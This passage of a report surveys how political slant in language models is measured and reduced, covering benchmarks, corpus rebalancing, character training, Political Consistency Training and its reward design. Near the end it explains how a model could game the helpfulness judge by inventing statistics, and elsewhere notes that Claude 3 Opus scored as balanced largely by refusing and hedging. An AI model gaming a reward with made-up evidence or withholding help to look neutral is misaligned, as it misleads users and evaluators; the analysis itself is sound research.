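The method can also miss slant, because a model can mention both sides and then recommend one. The critic had language models check the answers to the remaining questions for this, and 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) also cites research in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality. The *Post*'s test is therefore good evidence that short answers often leave out conservative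 arguments, but 80% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT does so in ordinary use.

### Balanced essays, one-sided answers

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness on Anthropic's paired requests in April 2026. Two months later, the *Post* found that Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers. Even without the 30-word limit, a model could score well on one test and poorly on the other.

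Each request in a pair tells the model which side to argue, but a single question, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, leaves that choice to the model. A model could therefore pass every paired test by writing equally good essays for and against 100 policies, yet give only the left-wing case whenever someone asks a plain question.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes an evaluation that takes this difference into account. Experts designed a procedure that sorts requests by type and then applies standards specific to each type, with separate categories for requests to argue a position and for "should" questions. A one-sided essay can be the right response to a request to argue a position but a fault in an answer to a "should" question.

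The next table compares the companies' results. The last column, taken from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, is liberals' average approval of a model's usual answers minus conservatives' average approval.

| Company | Pairs passed in Anthropic's 2025 test | Left-only answers in the *Post*'s test | Liberal minus conservative approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% | 0.07 |
| xAI | 96% | 40% | 0.01 |
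| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% | 0.06 |
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% | 0.12 |
| Meta | 66% | Not tested | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 70% | Not tested |

The tests used different versions of the models, so only large differences mean much. Of the four companies with results in every column, OpenAI did worst each time. Grok's results were mixed. It passed 96% of the pairs and its approval gap was almost zero, but two fifths of its answers to the *Post* were left-only. The gap is small partly because it averages over issues. Liberals liked Grok's answers on abortion and affirmative action more than conservatives did, and the reverse was true on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

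Using language models as judges may also contribute to the difference between developers' scores and readers' opinions. Hall argues that companies shouldn't grade themselves, partly because models' ratings of slant often differ from those of American readers. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that edits by language models made people more receptive to news articles across party lines, but that the models overestimated how well the edits had worked.

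### Is the slant in the answer or in the reader?

How slanted a text seems depends partly on the reader. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students American television coverage of the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same reports, and each group thought the coverage was biased against its side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect.

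Perceptions of chatbots are also easy to change. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT tried to correct a mistaken belief about the economy. Some participants first read a warning that the model was biased against their party. The warning made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to see such a bias, although everyone talked to the same model with the same instructions. A politician who calls a chatbot biased can therefore apparently make it seem more biased without any change to the model. The warnings also made the model less persuasive. On a scale from 0 to 4, belief in the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest one. Participants who got the strongest warning also argued more, so their conversations differed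 from the others.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoided some of this by hiding the models' names. Their results also don't fit the hostile media effect very well. If readers had seen only hostility to their own side, Democrats would have thought the models leaned right, but they usually agreed with Republicans that the models leaned left.

That agreement doesn't prove the models were unfair. If both parties associate climate science with Democrats, an accurate summary may seem Democratic to everyone. The researchers reply that their topics mostly involve conflicts between values that facts can't settle. This is a good answer for the death penalty, but it limits what the method can test. Hall told Harrison that on some matters of fact or principle, other considerations may have to outweigh perceived slant.

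*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* gives a more ambitious reply. It draws on research about mediation to argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. If that is right, researchers should measure readers' reactions, and the hostile media effect is one of the conditions under which a neutral model has to keep that trust.

The study's standard, maximum equal approval, has two steps. Researchers first discard any answer if another one would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. A refusal that scores 0.40 with both sides is perfectly balanced, but researchers would discard it in the first step if another answer scored 0.68 and 0.69. Of the eight kinds of answer tested, GPT-5.4's balanced answer met this standard most often, on 60% of the issues.

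The reply is convincing for disputes about values, where a source that only one side trusts can do little to inform the other. It is weaker for disputed facts. The authors expect readers to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push models towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. Readers can also object to accurate statements they dislike, and a model trained only for approval might learn to omit them.

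### Readers in more than one country

All the participants in these studies were American, and no one appears to have published a comparable study that asks readers in several countries to judge models' answers about international disputes. Existing international collections of ratings aren't a good substitute. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* considered two, PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM's participants wrote their own questions, so people on opposite sides didn't rate the same answers, and Community Alignment contains no political questions.

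*Poli-Bias* (2026) covers conflicts between states but uses no human readers. It gives a model two scenarios that are legally identical but have different countries as aggressor and target. A model judge then rates the inconsistency between the two answers from 0 to 3 for each of five kinds of bias. This can reveal a double standard, but it doesn't show whether Ukrainians, Russians and Indians would accept the same account of Crimea.

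Researchers could test that by showing the same answers, carefully translated, to readers in both countries and in several countries outside the dispute. The 1985 experiment suggests that even the best answer might get little approval from either side. Seeking equal approval would also give the public of an invading country as much weight as the public of the country it invaded. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* accepts that one side's approval should perhaps count for more in some conflicts, but it doesn't specify which ones. In Russia, publicly calling for the return of Crimea to Ukraine is a crime, so some participants may not dare to approve of an answer that calls the peninsula Ukrainian.

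## Training and instructing models to be even-handed

Developers can try to correct a model's slant by changing its training text, its post-training or its instructions. Most experiments test the last two, because few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model again.

### Changing the corpus

The simplest approach is to delete political text from the training data, but no one appears to have pretrained a large model without it and then measured the model's politics. The closest evidence comes from attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models, some trained on a corpus without documents about hazardous biology. A strong filter based on a list of blocked terms removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Filtering in several stages usually did less harm to the models' general knowledge but was slightly worse at keeping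 out the hazardous biology.

A political filter might remove less text. Ceron and colleagues classified 5.7% of the documents in Dolma as leaning left or right. But their classifier often confused neutral and partisan articles, so a filter built on it would leave a lot of slanted text in the corpus and remove neutral reporting.

A bigger problem with filtering out political text is that a model which had never read the arguments about abortion couldn't explain them, let alone make each side's case in terms that side would accept. Political opinions also turn up in film reviews and food blogs, so a thorough filter would have to delete many documents about other subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports this problem with medical knowledge, which models can pick up from short passages inside longer documents. It filters individual tokens instead, which keeps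 more of the harmless text.

Rebalancing keeps the political text but changes its proportions. The Dolma sample contained 12,790 left-leaning documents and 4,644 right-leaning ones. To balance them, a developer could discard 64% of the left-leaning documents, which is less than 3% of the corpus, or repeat each right-leaning document about 2.8 times. The model would lose little general knowledge either way, but discarding would remove a lot of newspaper reporting, and repeating would mostly duplicate blogs.

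Rebalancing could also create new slants. In Dolma, 80% of the documents that take a position on environmental protection want more of it, and about 41% of those that take a position on immigration want to limit it. Suppose each position appears only in documents from its own side. If a developer balances the corpus overall by discarding 64% of the left-leaning documents, support for environmental protection falls to 59%, but support for limiting immigration rises to 66%, a clear slant to the right. To avoid this, the developer would have to rebalance each topic separately.

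Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document their corpora. They don't recommend aiming for equal shares of every opinion, because that could extend to defenses of Nazism.

Elbouanani and colleagues came closest to testing rebalancing in their experiment with Wikipedia and Grokipedia. After training on Wikipedia's political articles, a model adopted left-leaning users' positions more often than right-leaning users', by 13.1 percentage points. After training on Grokipedia's, it adopted right-leaning users' positions more often, by 1.2 points. These figures are averages, so they don't show whether the model became balanced on each issue.

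Developers could also write new training documents, such as fair summaries of political disputes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried something similar for a different goal, adding text about AI systems that behave well. After identical post-training, the model misbehaved in 9% of test cases, compared with 34% for a model without the added text. Adding text about AI systems that behave badly also reduced misbehaviour, though by less, so the effect doesn't always match the content of the added text. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several such experiments and finds mixed evidence that the effects survive later training. In one of them, the effects were weaker when models had to resist active pressure, which is a concern for political neutrality because users often push models to agree with them.

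For disputes between states, adding text in other languages seems more promising, since it could supply accounts that are rare in English. This is mostly a proposal too, since Apertus's developers added other languages to serve more speakers, not to correct a slant. Adding text could also introduce a new slant, since Waight and colleagues found that even general Chinese web text made Llama 2 more favourable to China. Nor does text in another language guarantee a different outlook, as Weeber and colleagues cite research that found Western biases in models trained only on Arabic. If the training budget is fixed, every added token also displaces an English one, so the model could lose some of the specialised knowledge that people publish mainly in English.

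### Character training and system prompts

Anthropic works mainly on post-training. In what it calls character training, it uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit a written list of traits. The political traits it has published date from early 2024 onwards. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". A third is to inform people rather than push them to question their views.

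Some of these aims can conflict. One trait rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", but Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. A good persuasive essay might change someone's mind, so a lot depends on how "unduly" is interpreted. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits. It reports scores for finished models, which don't show how much of their even-handedness comes from character training.

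Anthropic then repeats the message in the system prompt for every conversation on Claude's website. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 instructs the model to respond to a request for an argument by giving the case that the position's defenders would make. The model should present the argument as theirs and end with opposing perspectives, even when it agrees with the position. It may decline to give its own opinions, as a person at work might. Companies that build products on Claude don't get this prompt automatically and can set their own political standards. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was working with three outside organisations, including The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

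OpenAI discloses more about its goals than about how it trains models to meet them. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that developers can override the Spec's default of objectivity, but may not present an assistant as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda, and that OpenAI can cut off those who do.

American readers saw less slant when researchers told models to be neutral. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without Anthropic's system prompt and found that the prompt raised its score for balanced language from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average hardly changed. This result partly reflects different standards for a good answer. Anthropic's prompt includes an instruction to add opposing perspectives, while the helpfulness judge deducts points when an answer discusses them at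 length.

### The contrastive pairs and the two scores

Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, developed Political Consistency Training, a method meant to improve both scores at once. Their benchmark has 50 pairs of left-wing and right-wing subjects. Some pairs are obvious, such as MSNBC and Fox News or Planned Parenthood and the National Rifle Association. Others are looser, such as Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel, or empathy and logic.

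The researchers ask a model to explain how each subject is good, bad, right and wrong, using five phrasings. One is simply "Argue that", and another ends with "Don't hold back!" This gives

50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of requests

For the first score, sentiment consistency, a model judge compares the framing of both answers in a pair. Its instructions describe 38 techniques, such as hedging only the inconvenient facts, or writing that one side "stated" something while the other "claimed" it. The judge reports no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.

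For the second score, helpfulness consistency, the judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Refusals, lectures and heavy hedging lower the rating. The name is slightly misleading because the score is an average over all answers. A model that was fully helpful about every left-wing subject and only partially helpful about every right-wing one would still get 75%, and only the sentiment judge could detect the difference.

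The researchers use both scores because either one alone is easy to game, as results from older models show. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, scored 48.6% on sentiment consistency, higher than any of the newer commercial models in the comparison, but only 24.4% on helpfulness. It was more balanced largely because it gave everyone so little help. OpenAI's o3 had the opposite problem, scoring 87.2% on helpfulness but only 34.7% on sentiment consistency.

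### The reward

The training requests were based on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model picked out about 500 issues with a clear left–right divide in American or Western politics. The team used these to write 500 requests of the form "Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is", and 500 of the form "Tell me about X".

For the "how good" and "how bad" requests, the reward depends only on helpfulness, which the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores from 0 to 5. A fixed table converts the score into a reward from −4 to 2. A refusal gets a reward of −2.

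The "Tell me about" requests train the model to be balanced. Before training, Gemini wrote two reference answers on each subject, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. During training, Gemini places the model's answer on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the left reference) to 5 (as right-wing as the right one). It also scores the answer's substance from 0 to 2. The reward is

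reward = balance × substance

| Judge's score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance points | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Substance points | 0 | 1 | 3 | – | – | – |

Suppose the model writes four answers to "Tell me about gun control". The points below follow the researchers' table, but the judge's scores are invented.

| Answer | Position | Substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
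| Lists facts without assessing them | 3 | 0 | 4 × 0 = 0 |
| Covers both sides, concludes that the debate continues | 3 | 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Gives evidence and a conclusion, leans somewhat left | 2 | 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Gives evidence and a conclusion, balanced | 3 | 2 | 4 × 3 = 12 |

If the reward added the points instead of multiplying them, the four answers would get 4, 5, 5 and 7. The bare list of facts, which earns nothing under multiplication, would then earn more than half as much as the best answer, and the model could do fairly well with answers like that.

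The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same request:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group)/standard deviation of the group

The average here is 5.5 and the standard deviation is about 4.3. The balanced answer has an advantage of 6.5/4.3 ≈ 1.5, so training makes answers like it more likely. The left-leaning answer also has a small positive advantage of about 0.1, because two of the other answers were worse. As the model improves and more of its answers are balanced, a slanted answer will fall below the average.

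Under Political Consistency Training, an answer earns full points for substance only if it reaches a real conclusion. The conclusion can be nuanced, but saying that the subject is complex isn't enough. This requirement conflicts with Anthropic's and OpenAI's aim that models not take sides on subjects such as abortion. The method therefore suits a definition of neutrality as equal treatment better than one that forbids a model to take a position.

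### Results

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and used GPT-5.5 to judge the results. They also ran Anthropic's paired requests on most of the models.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
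| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | Not reported |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

After training on about 1,000 requests, a fairly small model overtook much larger ones on both scores, but it was still far from perfectly consistent. If slight bias earns half credit and frequent bias earns none, its score of 61.5% means that the judge found some bias in 38.5% to 77% of the pairs. The lower figure applies if every case was frequent, and the higher if every case was slight.

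### Why the developers' scores are higher

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% on Anthropic's pairs and 39.3% on sentiment consistency, so differences between the tests must account for most of the gap. Anthropic's judge assesses whether two answers are about equally helpful. The judge used by Phan and colleagues checks for any difference in framing, using a long list of examples. Two essays of equal length and quality can score well on the first test and lose points on the second because one is slightly more sceptical.

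Anthropic pairs opposing positions on the same topic, whereas the contrastive pairs compare different subjects, so some differences between the answers come from the subjects themselves. For example, an accurate account of Ronald Reagan's failings will differ from an accurate account of Barack Obama's.

The wording of a request also has a large effect. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% on helpfulness when asked to argue a position, but 38.4% when told not to hold back. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% on sentiment consistency when asked to argue a position, but 18.0% when asked plainly to say how good or bad something is. Anthropic's calmer requests seem to avoid much of this problem.

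The contrastive pairs are better for finding subtle differences, and Anthropic's pairs are a better guide to whether both sides get usable help with ordinary requests. GPT-5.5's score of 38% therefore doesn't mean 62% of its political answers are biased, and a score above 90% on Anthropic's pairs doesn't mean a model's wording is free of slant.

### Transfer to other tests

The rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's pairs is good evidence that the effect of training generalized beyond the training requests, since Anthropic's requests are worded quite differently. More hedging is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the trained model also stopped refusing and the share of its answers that mentioned opposing perspectives rose only from 39% to 43%.

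In another test, the model chose between outcomes for different numbers of people, and its choices were used to calculate how many people from one group it treated as equal to one from another. The model valued other racial groups differently from white people by a typical factor of 38 before training and about 3.3 afterward. For political groups compared with moderates, the factor fell from about 28 to 5. Forced choices like these are a crude way to measure values, but the training did not involve trade-offs between lives.

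The model's policy preferences also moved toward the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at 9.5. The scale is approximate because another language model simulated the politicians' preferences. Grok 4.3 was the closest of the tested models to the middle, at 3.0, but had the worst result on Anthropic's pairs. A model can evidently have fairly central policy preferences and still treat the two sides unequally.

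### Judges, reference answers and counterparts

Using Gemini for training and GPT-5.5 for evaluation reduces the risk that the model learned only to score well with one judge. The researchers also repeated the evaluation with three other judges, and the trained model came first on average every time. But its sentiment consistency ranged from 45.2% with DeepSeek as judge to 61.5% with GPT-5.5. The researchers say the ranking of the models stayed the same, but the order below first place changed. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 was ahead of Grok 4.3 on average with GPT-5.5 as judge and behind it with Gemini. All the judges also received the same list of slanting techniques, so any mistakes in the list would affect all their evaluations.

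The reference answers are a bigger weakness because they define what counts as balanced. Suppose fair readers would place the left reference at −4 and the right one at 8, with 0 being fair. Training toward the midpoint, (−4 + 8)/2 = 2, would push the model to the right. When the researchers checked whether models could write usable references, they rated 97.6% of Gemini's pairs usable but only 44.6% of GPT-5.5's, whose left and right versions were often hard to tell apart. Gemini's two answers therefore differ clearly, but one could still be further from fair than the other. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest having people write the references.

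The choice of counterparts is also political. One pair matches Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. Many people would expect a fair model to criticise Fuentes more harshly, and the benchmark might count that as bias. Another pair matches immigration reform with border security, which aren't opposites, since many voters want both. Poor pairs can't explain all of the low scores, however. Each pair contributes 2% of the total, so ten bad ones could lower a model's score by at most 20 points, and every commercial model in the table fell more than 50 points short of a perfect sentiment score.

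Phan and colleagues also trained only one model and, like Anthropic, tested only single answers and not longer conversations.

### Removing a political direction inside a model

Researchers can also alter a model's internal state while it writes, without retraining it. Llama 3.1 8B represents text at each layer as a list of 4,096 numbers, h. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes how researchers used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to look for a direction ω in this model that separates Republicans from Democrats. The dot product s = h · ω gives a partisan score, and if ω has length 1, subtracting sω from h makes that score zero. The study found that post-training leaves this partisan structure intact, even though the finished assistant sounds more neutral.

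Removing the direction only sometimes works. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), it turned a passage about Bernie Sanders into a plain biography and produced a balanced text on the minimum wage. Texts about repealing Obamacare and adding judges to the Supreme Court still leaned left. One likely reason is that a model stores political leanings in more than one direction, or restores them in later layers. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) applied a related method in more than 30 languages and reduced political leaning considerably in a DeepSeek model but only moderately in a Mistral one.

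The method needs examples from both sides. Tweets from members of Congress can separate Democrats from Republicans, but they would be a poor source for a direction on Crimea, since most members of both parties reject Russia's claim to it.

### Other languages

Almost all of this training and testing is in English. The best evidence on whether its effects carry over to other languages comes from Weeber and colleagues, who moved Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B left or right using training sets of 20,000 English examples each. The models' answers shifted almost equally in four other Western languages. Training to the right had a larger effect because both models leaned left at the start. In longer texts, however, most of the right-trained versions still leaned left, though less strongly.

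Training that shifts a model's political leaning by the same amount in every language can make it balanced in all of them only if it started in the same place in each. Suppose a model scores −3 in English and −1 in Turkish, where 0 is balanced. Training that adds 3 in both languages makes the English answers balanced but moves the Turkish ones to 2. Some evidence suggests that starting points do differ. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models were most left-libertarian in English and often more centrist or right-leaning in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. Weeber and colleagues found few such differences, but they compared only five widely used Western languages and warn that results might differ for Chinese or Arabic.

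They also trained their models to take a side. Equal treatment might transfer better to other languages, because it is a way of handling requests and doesn't depend on the model's initial political leaning. It might also not transfer at all. No one seems to have trained a model for balance in English and then tested it in Russian or Hindi. Chupilkin recommends evaluating models in every language in which people use them.

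### Disputes between states

Political Consistency Training deliberately leaves out most disputes between states. When Phan and colleagues filtered Wikipedia's list, they dropped regional conflicts that have no clear left and right sides in American politics. They say the method could work for other political systems if the topics were changed, but they haven't tried it.

The helpfulness half would probably adapt well. A developer could reward a model for writing Kyiv's case and Moscow's case with equal care. The balance half would be harder to adapt, because it rewards the midpoint between two slanted answers. If one reference answer on Crimea argued subtly for Ukraine and the other for Russia, the highest reward would go to an answer halfway between them, although international law supports Ukraine's claim. The midpoint might be reasonable for a question such as whether Western weapons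 have prolonged the war. Developers would have to decide before training which questions should reward the midpoint, and governments would dispute their choices.

Telling models to be unbiased barely changed their choices between rival accounts of historical disputes. Training might also do little to correct a model's slant if the judge shares it.

### Truthfulness and balance

Training a model to be truthful might itself give it a political slant. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers during post-training, to tell true statements from false ones. They used models of three sizes and four sets of statements, from which they had removed the little political content they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements. Of the 12 models, 11 gave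 the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause of the left lean. The results by topic don't fit well with the explanation that the facts favour the left. The lean was strongest on labour unions and less than a third as large on climate change, where the evidence most clearly supports one side's central claim. On the death penalty and taxes, the models leaned right. True statements and left-leaning ones may also share a style, such as fewer negations. A simple model that uses only short runs of words showed a similar lean on one of the four sets, so style may explain part of the result. GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may have made one side sound more factual.

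Their reward models were small, and the study is too old to support many conclusions about current assistants. The question it raised is still open. Phan and colleagues cite the study as a reason to correct models after other training, and Ceron and colleagues call for research on how political stances relate to factual accuracy.

The two goals conflict mainly where one side's position rests on a factual mistake. Phan and colleagues partly allow for this by including false balance, or presenting a fringe view as equal to a consensus, among the slanting techniques they list. But their reward is still highest at the midpoint between the two references, so a judge has to recognize when the midpoint is misleading and mark the answer down, against the general direction of its instructions.

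Their helpfulness judge could also reward made-up evidence. To get a high score, an answer needs specific evidence such as statistics, dates or court cases, but the judge isn't instructed to check whether the evidence is real. A model could therefore raise its score by inventing a statistic for each side, and two equally persuasive answers with false numbers would look even-handed. Developers could reduce this risk by checking the facts in both answers before comparing them, and by giving no reward for evidence that fails the check.
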